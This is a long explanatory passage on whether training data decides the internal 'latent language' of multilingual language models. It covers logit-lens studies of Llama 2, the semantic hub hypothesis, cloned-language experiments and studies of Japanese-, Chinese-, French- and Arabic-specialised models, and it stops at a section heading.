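# Does training data decide which language a model uses internally?

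## What a latent language is and how it was first found

The latent language of a multilingual language model is the language that the model's intermediate layers appear closest to, by some stated measure. It can differ from the languages of both the prompt and the answer. When researchers decode the middle layers of such a model into words, they often find English words, even when the prompt is in French and the answer is in Chinese. These models were trained mostly on English text, which suggests that the middle layers lean towards whichever language made up most of the training text.

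In 2023, an Estonian news report described a chatbot as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quoted that line as an example of a common assumption and reported what seems to be the first experiment to test it. The paper gave two reasons why the question matters. If a model uses English as an internal intermediate step, English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor may influence what it writes in every other language. If it doesn't, researchers need to explain how a model trained on so little Chinese or German text handles those languages as well as it does.

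### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens: whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *Llama 2* (2023). For each token in the prompt the model looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

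new vector = old vector + f(old vectors at this position and all earlier ones)

Here f is a function that the layer learned in training. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. It has the same number of entries at every layer, 4,096 in the smallest Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, or 7B, and 32 layers) and 8,192 in the largest (70 billion parameters, or 70B, and 80 layers). Because f takes in the earlier positions, the state at the last position of a prompt can contain information from the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from this state.

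To make its prediction, the model uses one more part, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state by this matrix gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust the numbers in all these parts so that the final hidden state gives a high probability to the token that really came next in the text. The objective scores only that final prediction, so it doesn't directly constrain the middle layers or which language they resemble. A language's corpus share is the fraction of the training tokens that are in that language.

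### The logit lens

Since every hidden state has the same number of entries as the last one, a researcher can take a state out of, say, layer 20 and treat it as though the model had finished:

p = softmax(W_U h)

Here h is the hidden state after the rescaling that the model normally applies just before its output, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and p is the resulting set of probabilities over the vocabulary. This technique, called the logit lens, dates from 2020. Applying it to each layer, from the bottom of the model to the top, gives a series of provisional next tokens.

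The formula gives an answer for any vector of the right size, even if the answer is meaningless. Reading p as information about layer 20 assumes that directions in the hidden state mean roughly the same thing at layer 20 as they do at the end. There is some reason to expect this, since each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it, but nothing in training guarantees it. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed a version with a learned correction for each layer. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, argue that the assumption is most doubtful in the early layers, and show that other ways of measuring can give a different latent language for the same state.

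The lens also misses part of the hidden state. A token's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row in the matrix, so any part of the state at right angles to all the rows has no effect on p. Later layers may still use that part.

### The Llama 2 experiments

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to the last position of a prompt, in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. They needed prompts with one obvious next word, and they wrote three kinds:

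- Translation. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, and breaks off where the Chinese should go. German and Russian also served as source languages.
- Repetition. The layout is the same, but the Chinese word stands on both sides, so the correct answer is a copy.
- Cloze. After two solved examples comes a sentence with a gap, for instance a description of something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

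They also needed to know which language a decoded token belongs to. Many tokens are ambiguous ("an" occurs in English, French and German), so they kept only words whose first token identifies the language. That left 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The "probability of Chinese" at a layer is the probability that the lens assigns to the correct Chinese word, and the "probability of English" is defined the same way for its English counterpart. The two need not add up to one, and both are close to zero in the early layers.

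Consider the prompt that ends with the French word *fleur* and calls for the Chinese 花. No English occurs anywhere in it. In the 70B model, a translation into Chinese runs as follows:

- Layers 1 to 40. The lens finds nothing usable. The entropy of p, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is about 14 bits, where a uniform spread over the whole vocabulary would be about 15. That is like a draw among some 16,000 equally likely tokens. Neither "flower" nor 花 stands out.
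- Layers 41 to 70. Entropy drops to one or two bits, as if only two to four tokens were in play, and the leading one is "flower".
- Layers 71 to 80. Probability moves from "flower" to 花, which the final layer ranks first.

The layer numbers are averages over many translation prompts. For the *fleur* prompt itself, Wendler and colleagues show that the 7B model's intermediate layers decode to "flower" and its last layer to 花. In *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, an ETH Board news article for general readers, Robert West, who led the work, places the crossover slightly later, saying that Chinese becomes likelier than English only in the last four or five layers.

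The pattern holds for all three sizes of Llama 2, for German, French and Russian as well as Chinese, and for Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. Two years later, Bayazit and colleagues saw it again in Llama 2 7B, on translation prompts where English was neither the source nor the target. The one clear exception in the original four languages is the Chinese repetition task, where Chinese rises alongside English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is the cause, because all their Chinese words were single tokens and most of their Russian words were not.

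Wendler and colleagues also tried Estonian on the 7B model. On translation prompts, the English word again came first and the Estonian word took over only in the final layers, though the model got fewer answers right. On copying, Estonian was ahead of English well before the last layer. The model failed the cloze task completely, so that result shows little. These experiments all used single, mostly concrete words in simple prompts. Wendler and colleagues call the tasks "toy-like", and a model writing a paragraph of Estonian might behave differently.

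### A concept space or a translation?

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama 2 as working in a "concept space", which represents meanings rather than the words of any one language. In their view, the representations in this space lie closer to English words than to the words of other languages. When they plotted hidden states and tokens together on a two-dimensional map, the path of a German-to-Chinese translation passed through a cluster of English tokens before it reached the Chinese ones. They do not conclude from this that the model translates word by word through English, for example from *fleur* to "flower" and then from "flower" to 花.

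A hidden state can decode to English without being English, because softmax can turn a modest difference in word scores into a large difference in probability. Suppose that a hidden state represents the idea of a flower and has no preference for either language in the part that the lens reads. Each word's score depends on how well its row in the unembedding matrix lines up with that idea. If the English row lines up somewhat better, "flower" might score 10 and 花 might score 6 (invented numbers). Softmax turns the difference of 4 into a ratio of e⁴, which makes "flower" about 55 times as probable.

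Wendler and colleagues support their reading with a second measurement, which they call token energy. It asks how much of a hidden state points towards output tokens at all. With u and u′ standing for rows of the unembedding matrix, the definition is

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens)

A low value means that most of the state lies in directions that matter little for the next token. In the 70B model, E is around 20% both in the first forty layers and in the layers where "flower" leads. It climbs to about 30% only after layer 70, when Chinese takes over. If the model had produced an English word and started again from there, one would expect E to rise in the English stage too.

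This is evidence against literal translation but doesn't rule it out. Low token energy shows that most of the hidden state represents something other than the next token, but not that this other content is independent of language. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge a limited understanding of how the concept space is built. They also observed hidden states without altering them, so they could not test whether the answer 花 depends on the English word "flower". It would if the model translates, because "flower" would then be a step in the computation. If the concept-space reading is right, "flower" may never occur in the computation and may appear only when researchers apply the output matrix to an intermediate state. Wendler and colleagues still describe English as a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

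Later work has not always distinguished these claims. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, use newer models to argue for a stronger claim, that these models select the meaning-bearing words of a sentence in a space close to English and then translate them. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites both studies as confirmation that models like Llama 2 implicitly reason in English-based spaces, which is more than Wendler and colleagues concluded. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) more carefully treats conversion into English and organisation around concepts as separate positions, and lists Wendler and colleagues under concepts.

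### Llama 2's training text

Neither reading explains why the language is English. Wendler and colleagues attribute this to the model's "overwhelming exposure to English during training", and West told the ETH Board that an English bias would make sense in models whose training data is around 90% English.

Touvron and colleagues ran a language identifier over Llama 2's pretraining corpus. It labelled 89.70% of the corpus as English. Another 8.38% received no language label, partly because some of it was program code. The other 26 languages they list make up the remaining 1.9% or so, with German at 0.17%, French at 0.16%, Chinese and Russian at 0.13% each, and Japanese at 0.10%. English makes up about 98% of the labelled text, roughly 900 times as much as Japanese. Estonian is not on the list, so its share is below 0.005%.

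These percentages appear to count documents, so the shares by token could be somewhat different. Even a small share is a lot of text, because Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens, and 0.13% of that would be 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese.

It is plausible that Llama 2 uses English internally because English makes up so much of its training data, but the Llama 2 experiments could not test this. All three model sizes were trained on the same kind of mix. The four main test languages have almost equal shares, between 0.13% and 0.17%, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about the effect of a larger share. English also differs from the other languages in ways besides its share. For example, it has more whole words in the vocabulary, and the lens can only report tokens in the vocabulary. Any of these differences could produce some of the effect, and in Llama 2 they all favor English.

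To separate the effect of English's share of the training text from that of its other advantages, researchers need models with a different mix of languages, or with a tokenizer less favourable to English. Wendler and colleagues asked for both. Such models are hard to identify because few developers publish how much of their training text is in each language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by letting models generate text at random and counting the languages that come out. It checks the method on Llama 2, one of the few models with published figures. It estimates that the widely used open-weight models are still strongly biased towards English, so finding English in their middle layers too would not show whether the cause is its share of the text or its other advantages.

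## The view that the most common training language anchors the space

If Llama 2's middle layers lean towards English because most of its training text was English, then those of a model trained mostly on Chinese should lean towards Chinese. On this view, a model with one dominant training language has an anchor language, meaning a single language whose words best describe the shared middle-layer space, whatever language the prompt is in. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats this almost as background knowledge. It attributes English's role as the pivot to the "abundance, diversity, and quality" of English text on the web, whereas the view in its pure form attributes it to abundance alone.

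### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) state the view most precisely in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They take the name from a neuroscience theory that a central "hub" in the brain integrates information from regions for sight, hearing and so on. In their account, a language model's early layers bring inputs with the same meaning close together, the middle layers compute on them there, and the last layers turn the result into the words the output needs. They extend this account beyond languages to code, images and sound.

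The hypothesis starts with a claim about sharing. Take a Chinese sentence, its English translation and an unrelated English sentence. In the middle layers, the hidden states should satisfy

sim(h_Chinese, h_translation) > sim(h_Chinese, h_unrelated)

where sim is a measure of similarity between vectors. Wu and colleagues compare two similarities because a single one is hard to interpret when the vectors have thousands of entries.

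They then add a claim about an anchor. Suppose that the prompt is 这篇论文太难, "This paper is so hard to", and that the next word is 写, "write". In a model whose dominant language is English, the middle-layer state h should be closer to the English continuation than to the Chinese one, even though the whole prompt is Chinese:

sim(h, "write") > sim(h, 写)

To test this, Wu and colleagues measure similarity by each word's logit-lens score. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the claim becomes p("write") > p(写) under the lens. This inequality can hold even if both probabilities are small.

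Languages could share a space without any one of them anchoring it, if translations lay close together in a region that no language's words describe well. Wu and colleagues therefore tested sharing and anchoring separately, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To test sharing, they used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. The similarity between translations rose above 0.8 and exceeded the similarity between unrelated sentences mainly in the middle layers.

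To test whether English anchors the space, Wu and colleagues ran Llama-3 on 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation scored above chance. The English word was clearly ahead after layer 17 and stayed ahead until layer 31, almost the end of the model. This extends the finding of Wendler and colleagues from artificial word lists to ordinary prose, but only for some of the words, because Wu and colleagues had to discard every position where a Chinese token was not a whole word or where its translation took more than one token. From a sentence meaning "Today is a happy day", they could keep only 今天 ("today").

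### Estimating the language of a layer

To include the rest of the text, Wu and colleagues built an estimator that assigns a language to a whole layer without needing pairs of translated words. It works as follows:

1. For each language z, run the model's own tokenizer over that language's part of mC4, a large collection of web text sorted by language. Counting the tokens gives p(w | z), the frequency of token w in language z.
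2. Use Bayes' rule to turn this into the probability that a given token belongs to each language: p(z | w) = p(w | z) p(z) / Σ p(w | z′) p(z′), where the sum runs over all languages. The prior p(z) is the same for every language, so it cancels.
3. Apply the logit lens to a hidden state h and weight each token's language probabilities by the result: p(z | h) = Σ p(z | w) p_lens(w | h), summed over the vocabulary.
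4. Average over all token positions, which gives one probability per language at each layer.

Here is the calculation for an invented vocabulary of three tokens and two languages:

| Token | Frequency in English | Frequency in Chinese | p(English given token) | Lens, middle layer | Lens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 写 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
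| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the middle layer, English scores 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for Chinese. In the last layer, the same calculation gives 0.22 for English and 0.78 for Chinese.

The equal prior matters because a prior based on corpus share would build that share into the measurement. If p(English) were set to 0.9, roughly English's share of Llama 2's corpus, English would score 0.91 in the middle layer and 0.60 in the last, even though the lens gives 写 a probability of 75% in the last layer. With equal priors, an English result has to come from the hidden states and the unembedding matrix.

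The method has trouble distinguishing a layer that decodes to digits and symbols from one that decodes to an even mixture of English and Chinese words. This is because a token that is equally common in both languages, such as the digit 7, pulls the estimate towards an even split.

### Four models compared

Wu and colleagues applied the estimator to 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. Besides the two Llama models, they used Baichuan-2, from the Chinese company Baichuan, and BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience. The middle layers gave these results:

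| Model | Dominant language, according to Wu and colleagues | English input | Chinese input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | English | English | English |
| Llama-3 8B | English | English | English |
| Baichuan-2 7B | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| BLOOM 7B | None | No clear language | No clear language |

In the final layers, the input language took over. The 70B versions of the Llama models behaved much like the small ones.

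The Baichuan-2 result is the best evidence for the view. When this model reads English and continues in English, its middle layers are closer to Chinese than to English. This would be unexpected if English had some special property that made it a convenient internal language for any model. The inference depends on Baichuan-2's corpus being mostly Chinese, which is open to doubt.

BLOOM is harder to reconcile with this view. Its training corpus is 1.61 terabytes, of which about 30% is English, 16% Simplified Chinese and 13% French (*BLOOM*, 2022). English is the most common language, with nearly twice as many bytes as the next. If that were enough, English should have appeared in the middle layers, but the logit lens didn't show it. The view could still hold if a language needs a majority, or at least a very large lead, to anchor the space. The null result may also only reflect how poorly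 the logit lens works on BLOOM. When Wu and colleagues looked at the closest tokens by hand, they mostly found symbols with no clear meaning. Translations still had similar hidden states in BLOOM's middle layers, so a shared representation doesn't seem to require a dominant language.

Comparing the two Llama models can't establish whether a larger share of English produces a stronger effect, because Llama-3's share is not public. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) repeats the developer's statement that more than 5% of the training text was high-quality non-English text in over 30 languages. For the later Llama 3.1, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) lists a mixture of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, and notes that the developer gave no full breakdown by language.

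*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-3 by looking at where hidden states lie instead of decoding them into words. It used 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The languages began in separate regions, moved together towards the middle layers and separated again at the end. The shared region lay around English, but Japanese and Korean never fully joined it. The anchor view may therefore fit some languages better than others, even when one language dominates the training data.

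Wu and colleagues also tested whether altering hidden states would change the output. While Llama-3 was continuing Spanish or Chinese text, they added the difference between its states for "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer. This raised the average sentiment score of the Spanish text from 0.143 to 0.159. Using the Spanish words *Bueno* and *Malo* instead raised it to 0.175. For Chinese text, the English words raised the score only from 0.178 to 0.179, and the Chinese words lowered it when they should have raised it. Most of these shifts are no larger than the variation across ten runs, so they are weak evidence.

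The effects on code and arithmetic were much larger. When Wu and colleagues added the difference between the rows for "start" and "end" in Llama-2, up to 67% of 159 Python calls changed from range(end) to range(0, end). They also used English number words to change sums such as 4=1+3. At the best setting, the model wrote the smaller number and then added the missing 1 in more than 90% of cases, giving 4=1+2+1. So directions associated with English words influence later computation. But these two experiments are better evidence for a shared space than for English as its anchor, because they didn't compare English with another human language, and "start" is also Python's name for the first of the two arguments.

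### Why frequency could have this effect

Wu and colleagues don't derive the anchor from how training works. The explanation below of why a language's frequency might produce one is an argument, not an experimental result.

Suppose that the model gives token w the probability p_w during training. The correction to the unembedding row W_w is then proportional to

(y_w − p_w) h

where y_w is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. The row of the correct token moves towards the final hidden state h, and the other rows move away from it. The layers below receive a matching signal. It asks them to change h in proportion to

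Σ (y_w − p_w) W_w

which mostly means moving h towards the row of the correct token.

Every language uses the same layers. If 90% of the tokens are English, about nine in ten training signals push those layers to move a state towards an English token's row in the output matrix. A middle layer that moves the state towards the English word for the current meaning therefore helps with most of the corpus. This step doesn't help with Chinese text, but a few late layers can reverse it. The model can also use everything its middle layers have learned from English to process Chinese, provided that Chinese meanings lie along the same directions. The most efficient arrangement may be one set of meanings aligned with English words, with a conversion to other languages in the late layers. By the same reasoning, a corpus that is 90% Chinese would give a Chinese anchor.

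The argument has a gap: middle layers could represent meanings along directions unrelated to any row and still lead to the right final prediction.

Experiments support parts of the argument. The unembedding matrix encodes how common each token is. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the output embeddings of the older models GPT-2 and BERT that tracks word frequency. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a single direction that closely reproduces token frequencies in four model families, ranging from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, the direction appeared within a few thousand steps. This agrees with *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), which found that models first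 learn to approximate raw token frequencies and only later learn to use other information.

Liu and colleagues write the final prediction as

p(w | context) ∝ p_corpus(w)^λ × L(w)

where p_corpus(w) is the token's frequency in the corpus, L(w) is the evidence from the context, and λ measures how far the model falls back on frequency. It tends to be high when the context is vague and to fall as the context becomes more informative. English was about 690 times as common as Chinese in Llama 2's corpus. If "flower" and 花 are equally common within their own languages and fit the context equally well, a λ of 1 would favour "flower" by 690 to 1. A λ of 0.2 would favour it by less than 4 to 1.

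But this can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues measured λ only at the final state, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states are almost at right angles to the frequency direction until the last step of the prediction. The most frequent tokens are punctuation marks and words like "the", so if frequency alone determined what the lens finds, the middle layers would decode to those tokens. Frequency might affect which of two words for the same meaning the lens finds, but it doesn't determine the meaning itself.

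There is also evidence that layers trained on one language keep promoting its words after the model is adapted to another. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer model on English alone. They then froze its layers and adapted it separately to German, French, Hebrew and Arabic by training small added modules and the input and output embeddings. From the second layer until the last two, few of the lens's top ten tokens belonged to the new language. Including 1% of their German data in the original training produced more German tokens but didn't change the pattern. In mBERT, an older model trained on text in 104 languages, up to 60% of the top tokens in the middle layers already belonged to a newly added language. The view predicts this contrast, but the English result is less surprising because the frozen layers could not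 adapt.

### Experiments with cloned languages

Real languages differ in grammar, script and subject matter as well as in how much text there is. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, removed those other differences by using two copies of English. They duplicated the vocabulary, so that every token had two numbers, and encoded each passage entirely in one copy or the other. The copies differed only in their token numbers and how much text each had. The model was not told that the two numbers for "flower" meant the same thing.

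The models were small, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. Schäfer and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained on all the text in a single copy reached 21.9, and one trained on half as much text reached 25.3. A model trained on the text split evenly between two copies reached 26.1 on each, slightly worse than the model trained on only half the text.

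But when the split was unequal, with 90% of the text in one copy, the model reached a perplexity of 32.8 on the rare copy, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on only that tenth of the text. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that a model trained on a single copy would have needed about twice as much text to do as well. When they trained models further on language-understanding tasks in the common copy, the skill also transferred better to the rare copy if the original split had been unequal. The advantage of the unequal split grew with larger models and longer training.

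Hidden states for the same text in the two copies also became more alike. The table gives their cosine similarity at five of the twelve layers, along with the results for English and French with separate vocabularies:

| Layer | Two copies of English, 50/50 | Two copies of English, 90/10 | English and French, 50/50 | English and French, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
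| 4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 12 | −0.21 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

For the copies, equivalent passages also came to produce more similar training updates, with the average cosine rising from 0.07 to 0.53. Learning from the common copy was therefore more likely to help the model with the rare one. The frequency argument depends on this kind of sharing, and only the unequal amounts of text can have caused it.

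High cosine similarity still isn't direct evidence for an anchor. The measure is symmetric, so it can't show whether the rare copy moved towards the common one or both moved somewhere new. Schäfer and colleagues did not decode the middle layers to check.

With real languages, most of the effect disappeared. As the table shows, a 90/10 split of English and French barely changed the hidden states, and the similarity of the corrections went from 0.04 to 0.05. When the two languages shared the tokens they have in common, that similarity fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14. French benefited somewhat from the English majority in the standard training run, but the benefit vanished with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small may depend on surface features, which identical copies share but real languages don't. Larger models gained more from a second language. It is still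 unknown whether imbalance brings real languages closer together in a model with billions of parameters, though BLOOM's similar states for translations suggest that imbalance isn't necessary at that size.

### Four predictions

If corpus share determines the anchor, four things should follow:

1. The anchor flips with the majority language. A model with mostly Chinese training text should have Chinese in its middle layers even when it reads and writes English. A model of this kind that decoded to English would count against the view.
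2. The anchor fades under balance. With equal amounts of two languages, neither should lead across all inputs. If English still led, something other than its share would have to be responsible.
3. The anchor follows continued pretraining, that is, further training of a finished model on new text. If developers train an English-dominant model on a large amount of Japanese, its middle layers should move towards Japanese. How far they should move depends on what counts as the share. Adding 100 billion Japanese tokens to Llama 2's two trillion would bring Japanese to only about 5% of the total, so a complete switch would mean that recent text counts for more than earlier text.
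4. The anchor strengthens steadily with share. If researchers raise English from 10% to 90% of the corpus in steps and keep the tokenizer and the quality of the text fixed, the middle layers should become more English at each step. A sudden jump would suggest a threshold, and a flat line would mean that share has little to do with it.

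## The view that a model has several latent languages and uses the nearest

If a model was trained on a lot of text in two languages, the frequency argument predicts only that neither should dominate for every prompt. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, propose that training data determines which latent languages a model has available, and that similarity to the source and target languages determines which of these appears in the middle layers. A model trained on English and Japanese should then use more English in its middle layers when it writes French, and more Japanese when it writes Chinese.

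A single anchor is a special case of this account. Llama 2's training data contained so little text in other languages that English was the only latent language available, so it was always the nearest. The two views make different predictions for models with two strong languages. If researchers change only the languages in the prompt, such a model's internal language should stay the same if it is an anchor, but change if the model uses the nearest latent language. This test is useful because the corpus and tokenizer are the same in every comparison.

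The idea developed over three papers. The preprint, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), considered only similarity to the target language. A short conference paper, *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), added the source language. The full paper of July 2025 extended the work from Japanese to three more languages.

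### Models, words and prompts

Zhong and colleagues chose two models for each of Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. One started as an English-dominant model and received continued pretraining in that language. The other was a balanced model, trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of two or more languages. They used Llama 2 as the English-dominant comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training | English | Specialised language | Other |
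|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | From scratch | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Swallow | 13B | Continued from Llama 2 | 10% | 90% Japanese | 0% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 13B | From scratch | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese | 7.4% |
| ChineseLLaMA2 | 13B | Continued from Llama 2 | 0% | 100% Chinese | 0% |
| Baichuan2 | 13B | From scratch | Not public | Chinese, share not public | Not public |
| Claire-Mistral | 7B | Continued from Mistral | 0% | 100% French | 0% |
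| Lucie | 7B | From scratch | 33.3% | 32.1% French | 34.6% |
| SambaLingo-Arabic | 7B | Continued from Llama 2 | 25% | 75% Arabic | 0% |
| Jais-family | 6.7B | From scratch | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | 11.6% |

The published figures for LLM-jp-3 add up to 101.8%, so at least one of them is slightly wrong. "Balanced" is also a loose description of some of these models. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, and Wu and colleagues treated the smaller Baichuan-2 as a Chinese-dominant model.

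For the models with continued pretraining, the percentages cover only the added text. Swallow's added text was 100 billion tokens, so Japanese makes up only about 4% of its training text overall. Zhong and colleagues don't specify how large a share a language needs before a model can use it as a latent language.

The test vocabulary is 166 words and their translations. Zhong and colleagues used a database comparing Japanese and Chinese vocabulary to choose words that have the same meaning but are written differently in the two languages. They translated these into the other languages with GPT-4 and corrected its mistakes, though they had limited means of checking the Arabic.

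They used cloze and translation prompts in the style of Wendler and colleagues, with two solved examples for cloze and four for translation. But they scored whole words instead of first tokens. For a word made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, its probability at layer i is

p_i(word) = p_i(x₁) × p_i(x₂ | x₁) × … × p_i(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

They score a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They read the first probability from layer i with the logit lens, add the correct first token to the prompt, run the model again and read the next probability from the same layer. This makes longer words usable but tends to lower their scores. A word of three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each scores 0.51, while a single-token word with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8. A comparison between two languages therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer splits their words.

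On cloze prompts in their specialised language, the balanced models mostly decoded to that language, while most of the models with continued pretraining still relied on English.

### Translation in the Japanese models

To test the effect of similarity, Zhong and colleagues used English, French, Chinese and Japanese as both source and target, giving 16 combinations. In four of these, the source and target are the same, so the model only has to copy. They treated French as close to English and Chinese as close to Japanese.

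Japanese became more probable in the middle layers as the source or target language became more like Japanese. When only one of them varied, the source affected the earlier middle layers and the target affected the later ones. Both Swallow and LLM-jp-3 followed this pattern, but Swallow usually mixed English and Japanese, while LLM-jp-3 tended to favour one at a time.

The difference shows when the models translate the French word *préparation* into Chinese, where the expected answer is 准备. In Llama 2's middle layers, the top token is "prepar", the beginning of the English word. Swallow's layers decode to a mixture of "prepar" and the Japanese 準備, and LLM-jp-3's decode to 準備. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains Japanese.

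This is good evidence against a single fixed anchor in these two models, because the latent language changed while the model stayed the same. The strength of each influence is less clear, because Zhong and colleagues present the results as curves and don't quantify the effect of the source or target language. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) roughly compared the two influences using 54 translation tasks in three other models. The output language significantly affected the decoded probabilities of 12 out of 13 languages, and the input language affected those of 7.

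### The "Probabilistic Cascade"

If the source language matters earlier and the target language later, a model translating between two languages that are near different latent languages should use first one latent language and then the other. Zhong and colleagues report this pattern in the balanced models and call it a "Probabilistic Cascade". The latent language closer to the source becomes more probable first. The one closer to the target then replaces it, and the target language itself replaces that at the end. For French to Chinese in LLM-jp-3, the order would be English, Japanese, Chinese. For Chinese to French, it would be Japanese, English, French.

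The curves are averages over the 166 words, so the sequence might not occur in any single translation. If half the words decoded to English around layer 25 and the other half to Japanese around layer 32, the averages would show an English peak followed by a Japanese one, even though no word had passed through both languages. To show that the sequence occurs within individual translations, researchers would need to count how many words go through the stages in order.

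Nor does the change from one latent language to another require a separate step in which the model selects a language. A simple model of the lens scores can produce it. Suppose that the hidden state is the sum of a part m, which represents the meaning, and a part c, which represents the languages of the prompt. The score of a word w is then

W_w · h = W_w · m + W_w · c

where W_w is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. If "music" and the Japanese 音楽 fit the meaning equally well, c decides between them. Suppose that a Chinese prompt adds 2 to the score of 音楽 and 0.5 to that of "music" (invented numbers). The difference of 1.5 makes 音楽 about 4.5 times as probable. A French prompt could have the opposite effect. As later layers replace information about the source with information about the target, c changes and so does the leading word.

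An experiment in the preprint gives this view some support. Zhong and colleagues took 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms that are single tokens in Swallow and averaged the change in the hidden state between layers 26 and 40 on translation prompts. Adding this average vector to the state at layer 26 changed the leading tokens from English to Japanese. The largest changes were in a few of the vector's 5,120 entries. The preprint gives an example of the effect but no success rate on new words, so it is unclear how reliably one vector can change the language without changing the meaning.

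### The preprint's results and an exception

The preprint used an earlier model, LLM-jp-v2.0, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. In the middle layers, Japanese was considerably more probable than English when the target language was Chinese, but English was more probable when it was French. Because the training data contained equal amounts of English and Japanese, frequency alone can't explain why the more probable language changed.

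Swallow used both English and Japanese internally, with English usually more probable. Japanese was more probable when Swallow translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese, the opposite of what should have happened if only the target language mattered. Zhong and colleagues suggested that French–Chinese word pairs in Swallow's training text might explain this, but they had no practical way to check.

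The source effect in their later papers offers a simpler explanation. Reversing a translation changes both languages at once, so when the target becomes French, the source becomes Chinese, which is close to Japanese. A strong source effect could outweigh the target effect. However, this makes the view harder to refute, because either result could fit without a rule for how much each language counts. In the short 2025 paper, Zhong and colleagues used a better design for this question. They kept English as the source while changing the target, then kept Japanese as the target while changing the source. They found that similarity to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese in both cases.

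### Questions about "our country"

Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the latent language affects the content of an answer. They wrote 49 questions whose answers differ between countries, such as the name of the highest mountain. For the Japanese models, the procedure was as follows:

1. Ask about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and record the model's two answers.
2. Ask the question again in Japanese, but replace the country's name with "our country".
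3. Track the probability of both recorded answers through the layers.

When the prompts were in Japanese, Llama 2 gave a higher probability to the American answer through most of the middle layers, and the Japanese answer became as probable only near the end. In Swallow and LLM-jp-3, the Japanese answer was the more probable one from earlier layers. When the prompts were in English, all three models gave a higher probability to the American answer. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered with the Japanese word for "English", while the other two answered "Japanese".

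The middle layers sometimes produced the American answer even when the question named Japan. In the preprint, Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2 in Japanese when the Japanese school year starts. Its middle layers decoded to "September" before the model gave the correct answer, April.

These results are weak evidence that the latent language causes the bias. There are only 49 questions, and each language stands for a single country. The two recorded answers differ in both language and content, so the method misses cases where a middle layer represents the Japanese answer in English words. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 were also trained on far more Japanese text than Llama 2, so they may simply have learned more about Japan, or learned that "our country" in Japanese text usually means Japan.

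### What makes a language near

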